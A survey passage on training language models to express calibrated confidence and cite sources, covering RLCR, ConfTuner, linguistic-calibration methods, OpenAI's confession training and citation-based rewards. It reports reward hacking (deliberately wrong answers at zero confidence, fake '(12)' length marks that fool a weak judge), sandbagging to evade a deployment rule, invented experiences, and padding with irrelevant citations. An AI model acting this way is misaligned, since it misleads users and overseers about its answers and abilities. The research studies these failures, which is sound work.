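On mathematics, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, although it solved far fewer problems. Some of this skill carried over to SimpleQA, where its calibration error was 0.459. The paper's abstract calls this on a par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is close only to Gemini's 0.451, and Grok-4's error was much lower at 0.307. Because the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, its error implies an average confidence of roughly 50%. Training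 on mathematics made the model less overconfident about obscure facts, but its confidence estimates were still far from usable.

The same researchers extended the method to the steps of a solution. The model gives each step a confidence, and the training procedure combines these into one number for the final answer, the only part it can check. Multiplying the confidences can hide errors. For example, ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution even though the model hasn't given any single step a low confidence. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify its weakest step. This version was better at separating right steps from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.788 compared with 0.741, according to a GPT-5 judge.

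### Calibrating confidence by supervised training

Reinforcement learning isn't the only way to use a proper scoring rule. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score in supervised fine-tuning. The model first answers a question and begins to state its confidence. At the point where it would write a number from 0 to 100, the method reads the probability $\pi_i$ it gives to each number $i$, and computes the loss

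$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i \left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

This loss is the average Brier score the model would get if it sampled its confidence from those probabilities. If answers of a certain kind are right two thirds of the time, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "67". Unlike the SFT method of Lin and colleagues, ConfTuner needs no target confidence, only a label marking each answer right or wrong.

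ConfTuner computes its loss after the answer is fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by choosing a worse answer, but it isn't rewarded for a better one either. ConfTuner therefore suits a finished model that needs a better confidence estimate, while RLCR trains the model to answer correctly and estimate its confidence at the same time.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, then tested them on it and on four other datasets covering mathematics, trivia, commonsense reasoning and misconceptions. The averages below come from their published figures.

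| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before and after | Average ECE on four other datasets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |

The gains on new subjects were again smaller than in training, and Qwen remained very overconfident even on HotpotQA. The theorem behind the loss describes the best possible result but doesn't guarantee that a given model will reach it.

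### Confidence reward hacking

Since RLCR adds a reward for accuracy to a penalty for poor calibration, a developer who cares more about calibration might double the penalty. This can backfire. If we multiply the Brier term by $k$, an honest answer with a chance $p$ of being right earns

$$p - k\,p(1-p) = p\,\big(1 - k(1-p)\big).$$

A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. The honest answer always earns more than that with $k = 1$, but with $k = 2$ it earns less than 0 whenever $p$ is below 50%, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose.

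Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and worked out which rewards prevent it. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence and the best available answer maximise the expected reward if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0$$

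for every $c$, and if a right answer at the lowest confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. The equality makes the true probability the best one to report. The condition at the lowest confidence removes any gain from being wrong on purpose. Every reward of this kind is an average of the threshold scores of Kalai and colleagues, with some thresholds counting more than others, plus a possible bonus for right answers.

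Qwen2.5 3B was trained on four datasets to see whether models exploit the bad rewards. These are its accuracies on HotpotQA questions with two of the source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

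Doubling the penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. In the most obvious cases, the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With both faulty rewards, accuracy fell to about zero on the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K but hardly changed on the original HotpotQA, with all its paragraphs. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when the hacking occurs.

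Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A reply of "Unknown" is an honest abstention, and doubling the Brier penalty in effect sets an abstention threshold of 50%. But if the model names a false city with zero confidence, a user who ignores the confidence score is worse off. On DeepMath, the model gave up even on easy problems, about half of which it could solve when trained on correctness alone. Its calibration error still improved, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the problem.

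Safe rewards still differ in which mistakes they penalize most. The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. One alternative gives $c$, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by about 0.08, while stating 40% lowers it by about 0.04. In most of the tests, models trained with rewards like this were less overconfident. But on DeepMath, this one reduced accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gives the model no incentive to answer less accurately.

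### Models that state only a few high numbers

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from the confidence levels it outputs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B before any calibration training (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*). All three relied on a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% of their answers had a confidence below 50%.

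This slows learning in a way that a short calculation makes clear. Training changes the model's preference for stating confidence $c_i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating $c_i$, $u_i$ its expected reward and $\bar u$ the average expected reward over all the confidences the model might state. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on some kind of question, but says "95%" in 99 replies out of 100 and "40%" in the other. Under the Brier score, "95%" earns −0.54 on average and "40%" earns −0.24. The push towards "40%" is about $0.01 \times 0.30 = 0.003$. If the model used the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.076, or 25 times as strong. ConfTuner's loss has the same gradient, so reading all the probabilities at once spares it the noise of sampling but not the slow start for rare numbers.

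When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted probability among a few confidence values it used often, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues found that AUROC rose for the same model, though only slightly on HotpotQA, so the problem probably also depends on the training data.

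The proposed fix, CalibSFT, is a round of SFT before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. It samples 50 answers to each question and labels each answer with the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 40% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get a label of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. Because 61% of the original labels were exactly 0 or 1, the training set includes equal numbers of examples for each label. The model learns to state its confidence from all the examples, but learns the reasoning only from those with right answers. Wang and colleagues report that this improved both calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement-learning methods on 16 benchmarks, at similar accuracy.

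CalibSFT resembles the older practice of sampling a model to label its training examples, and it also requires extra compute for the sampling. It shows that SFT and reinforcement learning are complementary here, because SFT gives the model a range of confidence scores to try and reinforcement learning rewards the scores that match its accuracy.

### Known answers and the place of human feedback

All of these methods calibrate the model to the checker's verdict, which may differ from the truth. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference text exactly. If the reference for Zermelo were "Freiburg im Breisgau", the answer "Freiburg" would count as wrong. If a checker rejected a tenth of right answers this way and accepted no wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time would get the highest average reward by stating 72% confidence. To limit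 such errors in mathematics, the researchers kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly.

Even a perfect checker leaves some choices to the developer. If the source text doesn't contain the answer, the model could say "not enough information" with full confidence or offer a guess with almost none. Tan and colleagues note that their theory doesn't determine which it should do. Many requests to chat models, such as those for advice or a summary of a dispute, have no reference answer. For these, a developer has to use a reward model, with the biases it learned from raters, and most users will judge the model's confidence by its wording rather than by a number.

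RLCR is a form of RLVR with a different reward. It is not RLHF in the strict sense, because no reward model is trained on people's preferences between replies, though people still choose the questions, supply the reference answers and decide how much calibration should count. ConfTuner is supervised fine-tuning. Leng and colleagues' PPO-C is RLHF, because it relies on a reward model's score rather than a known answer.

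Commercial chat models normally go through preference training too, and raters tend to prefer plain answers to hedged ones. None of the experiments described here applied preference training to a model after it had become calibrated, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to say "60%" would keep doing so.

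## Carrying calibration into ordinary prose

A model that answers "Freiburg, 60%" makes one claim and states its confidence in it. If a user asks for a short biography of Zermelo, the same model might write a paragraph with twenty claims, some certain and some close to guesses. Few readers want a percentage after each claim, so training has to teach the model which claims to hedge and in what words.

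### Twenty claims in one paragraph

Readers don't agree on what hedges mean. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it writes "probably", and one reader takes the word to mean 55% and another 85%. The word is calibrated for their average reading, but each reader is off by 15 points. Liu and colleagues note in *MetaFaith* that people use hedges differently across cultures, languages and contexts. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) allows for this by giving each hedge a spread of perceived confidence instead of a single number. However, the ratings behind each spread come from three small language models, which may disagree less than people do, or in different ways.

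A model's hedges could still be useful if it gave each one its own meaning and kept to it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence from the agreement among its repeated answers, then averaged that confidence over the sentences containing each hedge. This average differed from the model's confidence on new questions by 0.08 to 0.16 within the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. Much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked their hedges across datasets came from counting "no hedge" as one of the expressions. Without it, the rank correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader who learns what "perhaps" means in a model's trivia answers therefore can't rely on it meaning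 the same in its science answers.

The claims in a paragraph also depend on one another. If each of twenty claims has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, about two will be wrong, and the whole paragraph will be right only 12% of the time. If all twenty depend on whether the model has identified the right person, the paragraph is entirely right 90% of the time and entirely wrong otherwise. A confidence of 90% per claim is calibrated in both cases, but in the second the paragraph should open with one clear warning that the model may have identified the wrong person.

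Earlier sentences can also distort the model's confidence in later ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measured calibration across long answers whose parts a program could check. When average token probability was used as the measure of confidence, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. Methods that recalibrated the probabilities in bins did badly at the start but much better later, so part of the problem is correctable.

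Most open questions have no answer key either. If a user asks why Zermelo's 1904 proof of the well-ordering theorem met so much criticism, a program can check the dates in the reply but not whether the reply gives each reason the right weight.

### Rewarding a reader's forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that a long answer has no single confidence and is not simply right or wrong, but that people use it to answer other questions. The paper therefore scores those later answers instead of the text itself. It calls a model linguistically calibrated for a given reader if the model's text leads that reader to calibrated forecasts.

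Their method starts with a question from TriviaQA, such as which band sang "No Distance Left to Run". A language model turns the question into a request to write a paragraph on the subject. The chat model writes a paragraph $z$. A reader then sees the original question $x$ and the paragraph, and spreads probability over the possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that this forecast, $f(x,z)$, gives to the true answer $y$:

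$$R = \log f(x,z)_y.$$

This is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best when its paragraph leads the reader to the true probabilities. It also prevents confidence reward hacking, because a paragraph that gives an absurd answer with zero confidence leads the reader to assign almost no probability to the true answer, which earns the worst possible score.

Training has two stages. The base model, Llama 2 7B, first writes many paragraphs for each request, and a stronger model summarises them into one that states its confidence in each claim based on how often the claim appeared. The base model then trains on the summaries. This teaches it to express its own uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty is justified. In Band and colleagues' example, the summary gives a 90% chance that a song is by Alt-J and a 5% chance that it is by Blur. The song is by Blur, so a reader who believed the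 summary would earn a reward of $\log 0.05 \approx -3.0$, compared with $-0.7$ for a paragraph that gave Blur 50%.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with PPO on these rewards. Paying people to read every paragraph would cost too much, so Band and colleagues trained a substitute reader. One model extracts the candidate answers from the paragraph, and another assigns each a probability. These probabilities may not add up to 100%, so the reward includes a penalty when they don't. Without the penalty, a paragraph could get a higher reward by making every candidate sound certain.

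In the main test, human readers made forecasts from the paragraphs, with instructions to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. The ECE of their forecasts was 0.163 after the first stage and 0.116 after reinforcement learning. The figures for a simulated reader were almost the same, 0.166 and 0.108. The final model was much better calibrated than, and at least as accurate as, a version of Llama 2 that Band and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning for correctness alone.

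Each training paragraph is scored on only one question, so the reward leaves its other claims unchecked. If the reader has to name the band, an unsupported remark about the album's sales doesn't lower the reward. Band and colleagues tested these other claims indirectly by asking the model for biographies of 500 people, a task outside its training, and checking every objective claim. The ECE over claims was 0.301 after the first stage and 0.266 after the second. This was lower than the error of models trained without confidence statements, but more than twice the error on trivia. The reward also scores questions separately, so it can't distinguish independent errors from errors that all come from one mistake.

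Many of the confidence statements were percentages, which are hard to interpret in different ways. Band and colleagues leave open how well the method would work with vaguer words or with wording adapted to particular groups of readers.

### Training a speaker to be believed when right

Tone and detail can also make an answer convincing. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (*LACIE*, 2024) found that models often supported wrong answers with invented experiences, such as having seen a film in the cinema. Their method replaces the reader's probabilities with a listener's simpler decision to accept or reject the answer.

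A speaker model, Mistral 7B, gave ten answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A second copy of Mistral acted as the listener and estimated the probability that it would accept each answer. It was meant to judge only how confident the answer sounded, but it had trouble ignoring its own knowledge, so the researchers replaced the answer itself with a marker saying that they had removed it. They counted an answer as accepted if the listener's probability was above the median of 0.66, and ranked the outcomes as follows:

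1. A right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects
2. A right answer that it rejects
3. A wrong answer that it accepts

They built about 14,000 preference pairs from these rankings and used them to train the speaker with DPO. These pairs favour a hedged wrong answer over a confident wrong one, unlike the raters' preferences, which penalised hedges.

In the human test, five annotators judged the model's answers to 100 questions before and after training. The researchers presented the answers as a teammate's in a trivia game and excluded questions whose answers the annotator knew, which left 79 questions before training and 78 after. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

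| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answer rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong or missing answer rejected | 10 | 24 |

The annotators accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. The test was small, but the drop in accepted wrong answers was statistically significant.

Some of the improvement came from abstention, although the training pairs contained no examples of it. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the Mistral model gave no answer 25% of the time after training, up from 1%. The simulated listener's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74, but the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 76% to 55%. On TruthfulQA, which was not used in training, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while the share of informative ones fell from 99% to 90%.

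How much the listener contributes depends on the model. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained versions only to prefer right answers to wrong ones. For base models, training with the listener beat these versions by an average of 13.3 points of AUROC. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, however, AUROC was 0.72 with the listener and 0.71 without it, and ECE was 0.12 with it and 0.11 without. There, the listener mainly helped by raising the share of right answers accepted from 56% to 83%.

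A single accept-or-reject threshold also gives the speaker little incentive to distinguish 70% confidence from 95%, a weakness that Damani and colleagues found in rewards with one fixed threshold. The method checks only the short answer, so an invented story that makes a right answer more convincing can count in the answer's favour. After training, the model's tone on right answers became more authoritative and sometimes rude, as in a reply about Pearl Harbor that gave its reason as "Duh."

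### A number after every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, check a long answer more thoroughly by giving up on hedges. Their models write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with reference pages and gives it a factuality score on the same scale. Where $f_i$ is the factuality of sentence $i$ and $c_i$ its stated confidence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward rises with the average of

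$$f_i \log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i).$$

Zhang and colleagues used this reward with GRPO. They also tried DPO on pairs with identical sentences but different scores. The preferred version had the fact-checker's scores, and the other had random wrong ones. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, trained on one collection of subjects and tested on new subjects from that collection and on two other datasets. Error is a version of ECE for partly true sentences, and Rank is the correlation between confidence and factuality.

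| Method | WildHallucinations: error | Rank | Biographies: error | Rank | PopQA: error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.215 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.638 | 0.232 | 0.625 |
| SFT | 0.151 | 0.588 | 0.261 | 0.589 | 0.278 | 0.526 |
| DPO | 0.054 | 0.621 | 0.061 | 0.674 | 0.040 | 0.626 |
| GRPO | 0.082 | 0.631 | 0.111 | 0.687 | 0.051 | 0.630 |

Both forms of preference or reward training greatly reduced the error. They ranked sentences only slightly better than repeated sampling did, but about 20 times faster, because the model generates the numbers along with the text. SFT on the fact-checker's scores was much less effective. One possible reason is that ordinary SFT treats "9" and "2" as equally wrong when the target is "10", whereas the reward depends on how far the number is from the target.

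A plainly false sentence with a confidence of 0 earns the maximum reward, a loophole that Band's design avoids. To discourage such sentences, Zhang and colleagues add rewards for informativeness and format, and they report that answers kept their length and accuracy. They did not compare their method with Band's, because they wanted numbers that a program could process. Such a program can delete or flag doubtful sentences, but a person reading the paragraph has to read a score after every sentence.

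### Matching the wording to the model's own confidence

A developer can check whether a model's wording faithfully reflects its internal uncertainty even without an answer key. Liu and colleagues found that plain instructions to express doubt improved faithfulness only a little, and that methods designed to match confidence to accuracy could reduce it. One such method has the model list facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence. It lowered GPT-4o-Mini's faithfulness score on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, from 0.57 to 0.21.

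Their method, MetaFaith, is a set of prompts that describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. Across the datasets, these prompts raised average faithfulness by up to 0.24 over a simple instruction. Human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. When Liu and colleagues removed the self-awareness description but kept the hedging advice, between about half and four fifths of the gain remained in the four models they tested this way. On PopQA, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 with the simple instruction, 0.68 to 0.69 with the hedging advice but no self-awareness description, and 0.75 with MetaFaith.

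Training goes further than prompting. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, first train a model to give a numerical confidence after each sentence, rewarding it when the number matches how much its own sampled answers agree. The model also predicts how closely its numbers will match that agreement, and good answers earn a larger reward when this prediction is accurate. A separate language model then rewrites the numbers as hedges. The table gives average faithfulness over ten datasets on a revised scale, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

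| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No special prompt or training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with self-prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Without self-prediction, Qwen did well on PopQA, the dataset it was trained on, but poorly on most of the other datasets. The MetaFaith prompts also lowered accuracy here, by three points in Llama and four in Qwen. Training raised accuracy in both models, but its reward included correctness, so it still needed reference answers.

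Because the rewriting is separate, a developer can choose different hedges for doctors and schoolchildren without retraining the model. Someone still has to decide which words stand for 60%. Even a hedge that accurately reflects the model's confidence won't reveal a mistake the model makes consistently.

### Rewarding a separate confession

All of these methods train the text the user reads, where calibration competes with whatever else the developer rewards. OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty in a separate text, called a confession. The model writes it after answering, listing the instructions and standards the answer should have met, judging whether the answer met each one, and reporting any uncertainties. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the confession earns a reward only for honesty, and that admitting a fault does not reduce the reward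 for the answer.

A model could also learn to deceive the judge of its confessions, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes its tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so that tricking the grader earns more reward on average. If a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time, an honest admission earns more reward on average as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. Verifying it should be easy, because the model can point to the trick.

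They tested this by training a model against a deliberately weak judge, which graded both answers and confessions. The task was to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the judge became worse at spotting failed answers. The accuracy of the confessions nevertheless rose to nearly 100%.

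In a later training run, Barak and colleagues used tests outside the training data to compare the model's confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, it became much more likely to admit breaking a specific requirement instead of saying it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well.

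The judge needs no reference answers, so OpenAI could add confessions to any reinforcement-learning task, including those without an answer key. But a model can confess only to faults it can recognise. Barak and colleagues found that honest confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had broken a rule on purpose, so the method is better suited to exposing bluffs than sincere mistakes. A model could admit to guessing "Berlin", but it would have no guess to report if it had learned the wrong city. The confession also doesn't change how confident the answer sounds, so readers benefit only if the product shows them the confession or uses it to correct the answer.

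## Rewarding sources as well as answers

If a hedge prompts readers to check an answer, they can start with its citation. Citations can also help during training. A rater who doesn't know where Zermelo died can still see whether a quoted sentence supports the answer "Freiburg". Developers therefore began to train models on human judgements of answers and their sources together. But raters may also reward citations that only look like evidence, and the model may learn to add those.

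### Early models that quoted their evidence

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it on ELI5, a set of questions from Reddit users. The model could search, follow links and save quotations, and it then wrote its answer from those quotations. It first learned from about 6,000 human demonstrations. Raters then compared pairs of answers, each shown with its references, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The best version generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest.

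Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. They also preferred its answers, with citations removed, to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative.

Nakano and colleagues asked for references because raters can judge whether sources support a claim much more easily, and with more agreement, than whether the claim is true. But they admitted that their procedure rewarded references that raters would find convincing, even if they gave an unfair picture of the evidence. Citations also made the answers look more authoritative, so users might rely too much on incorrect ones.

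*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that backed each answer with one quotation from a page found through Google. The team restricted what the model could write inside quotation marks, so every quotation was word for word. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The best versions met both standards on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set from ELI5. Each set had fewer than 130 questions.

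GopherCite also used its reward model to determine when to abstain. When the system answered "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest reward scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on ELI5. The reward score was a better basis for abstaining than the probability the model gave its own answer. A reward model trained on preferences can therefore discriminate to some extent, at least between answers that raters would find well supported and those they wouldn't.

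An answer can be supported by its source and still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation makes the true answer hard to give here, because the model can't quote a page saying that Red Bull does not make people grow wings if nobody has written one.

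WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on the same test. Nakano and colleagues told raters to prefer trustworthy references, while GopherCite accepted whatever pages the search returned. That may explain part of the gap, but the two systems also differed in their base models and search methods.

### What users and researchers reward

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes on models with web search. Users asked their own questions, saw replies from two anonymous models and picked the better one. The researchers then added features of the replies to the Bradley-Terry model:

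$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\, \Delta_k.$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, and $\Delta_k$ is reply A's normalised lead on feature $k$, such as the number of citations. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly that lead is associated with winning. When $\gamma_k$ is 0.2, a lead of one unit raises reply A's chance of winning from 50% to 55%.

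The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations to find out whether it mattered if the citations supported the claims. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Some of the irrelevant citations led to loosely related pages, and others came with claims that went slightly beyond the source, problems a voter would notice only by opening the page and reading it.

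Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *SciArena*, where researchers judged answers to scientific questions. The number of citations had little effect on their judgments (coefficient 0.039). They tended to prefer answers whose citations supported the claim (0.155) and to reject those whose citations were irrelevant or contradicted it (−0.154).

The voters are the most obvious difference. Anyone could vote in Search Arena, while the SciArena votes came from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. A researcher may recognise that a cited paper is about something else without opening it. Scientific questions also give voters more reason to care about sources. In Search Arena, only 19.3% of requests asked for a simple fact, and many asked for recommendations, advice or creative writing.

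Extra citations were also a sign of extra research in Search Arena, but not in SciArena. Both models in a SciArena comparison worked from the same 30 passages, while each model in Search Arena ran its own search, and those that retrieved more also cited more. One of them, Perplexity's sonar-pro, won 63.9% of its contests with a large amount of search text and 57.6% with a medium amount. Voters may have liked what the wider search added to the answer rather than the extra citations that came with it.

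The labels don't match exactly either. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one class, so a strong dislike of contradictions could account for some of the negative coefficient. Both analyses are correlational. Neither had lay users and researchers judge the same answers, a comparison that would show how much the choice of voters matters.

### More sources or more citations?

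Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated the number of citations from the variety of their sources. They measured variety by entropy,

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four sources once each has an entropy of 2. If it cites each of them twice, it has eight citations but its entropy is still 2. Eight different sources would raise it to 3.

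The researchers reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons, controlling for answer length and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. People chose an answer 1.8 percentage points more often when it led by one standard deviation in variety, and 3.5 points less often when it had the same lead in number of citations. The effects were larger in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a second set of scientific questions, at +11.7 and −6.5 points.

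People therefore seem to value additional sources but dislike repeated citations of the same ones. This is compatible with the small positive coefficient Zhao and colleagues found for citation count, because they didn't control for variety and answers with more citations usually have more sources too. However, the effect of variety in the SciArena data was only just statistically significant, and none of these measures shows whether the sources supported the claims.

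Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs. The table shows, in percentage points, how much a lead of one standard deviation changed an answer's chance of winning in the SciArena data. Results in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Lead in | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
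| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | (+1.4) | (−0.4) | −12.8 |
| Length | (−1.2) | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | (0.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

The model judges favoured variety more strongly than people did, although they couldn't open any of the sources. Three of them also favoured longer answers. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained as a judge, had no length bias but penalised extra citations far more than people did. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these models would therefore train a different citing habit from the one people would reward, and that habit would depend on the model chosen.

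A further test changed only the reference lists. Shuffling the words in the titles or inserting wrong years reduced the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the links so that each title had the wrong one reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. People in ResearchQA penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by about 10 points per standard deviation, but the model judges did not do so reliably. These judges could see only how the references looked, and they responded mostly to that.

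Even with better access to sources, a model may not judge answers by an expert's standards. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 judging setups on 2,000 SciArena comparisons. The best, OpenAI's o3, agreed with researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When a second expert judged a sample of similar comparisons, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. Newer models may do better than o3, which dates from April 2025.

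### Four citations or ten

Suppose two versions of a text about Zermelo make the same five claims. The first has four citations and the second has ten. Both include the same three citations that support the claims beside them, each a different claim, and the rest support nothing.

The last two rows of the table use the coefficients from the two voting platforms as points per citation. This is only an illustration, because the real coefficients apply to normalised leads.

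| Reward | Four citations | Ten citations | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 4 | 10 | Ten |
| Citation precision | 75% | 30% | Four |
| Citation recall | 60% | 60% | Neither |
| Search Arena coefficients | 1.14 | 2.76 | Ten |
| SciArena coefficients | 0.31 | −0.61 | Four |

A reward based on the votes in Search Arena would thus behave much like a citation count. Optimisation would widen the gap between the effect of adding any citation and the effect of choosing a supporting one. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of 0.27 for an irrelevant citation multiplies the odds of adding one by $e^{2.7} \approx 15$. The extra 0.02 for a supporting citation multiplies the odds of choosing it over an irrelevant one by only $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$. Since supporting sources are usually harder to find, training would mostly teach the model to add links.

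On precision alone, a version with a single good citation would score higher than the versions with four or ten. A common compromise is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is 0.67 for the version with four citations, 0.40 for ten and 0.33 for one. To score 1 with all five claims, the model would have to support each of them and cite nothing irrelevant. It could also score 1 by deleting the two claims it can't support and citing only relevant sources for the other three.

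### Rewards for models that search

Newer search models, often called deep research agents, run many searches before they write a long report. Their developers usually combine several rewards, because citations are only one part of a good report. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives a full recipe. Each training question comes with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a good report should meet. The model searches and writes several reports, and a judge model checks every report against every criterion. The total reward is

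$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}.$$

$R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the weighted average of the criterion scores. $R_{\text{cite}}$ measures citation quality claim by claim. $R_{\text{format}}$ measures whether the output has the required structure, and $R_{\text{search}}$ measures whether the model used its search tools enough. GRPO then trains the model on these totals.

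The weights determine how much a good rubric score can make up for poor sourcing. Suppose two reports both get full marks for format and search. One scores 0.9 on the rubric but only 0.3 on citations, for a total of 0.81, while the other scores 0.6 on the rubric and 0.9 on citations, for a total of 0.78. Training would favour the report with the worse citations. Because GRPO compares reports on the same question, a component on which they all score the same has no influence. Once the model always follows the format, rubric and citations make up most of the remaining weight.

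*DR Tulu* (2025) also uses a rubric for each question, and argues that concrete items leave less room for a judge model's biases than a general verdict would. The judge scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1. Reducing bias is a reasonable aim, because Hou and colleagues found biases in overall comparisons, such as a preference for length. But if an item asks for a sourced statement of where Zermelo died, a judge without the source can confirm only that the report names a city and has a link.

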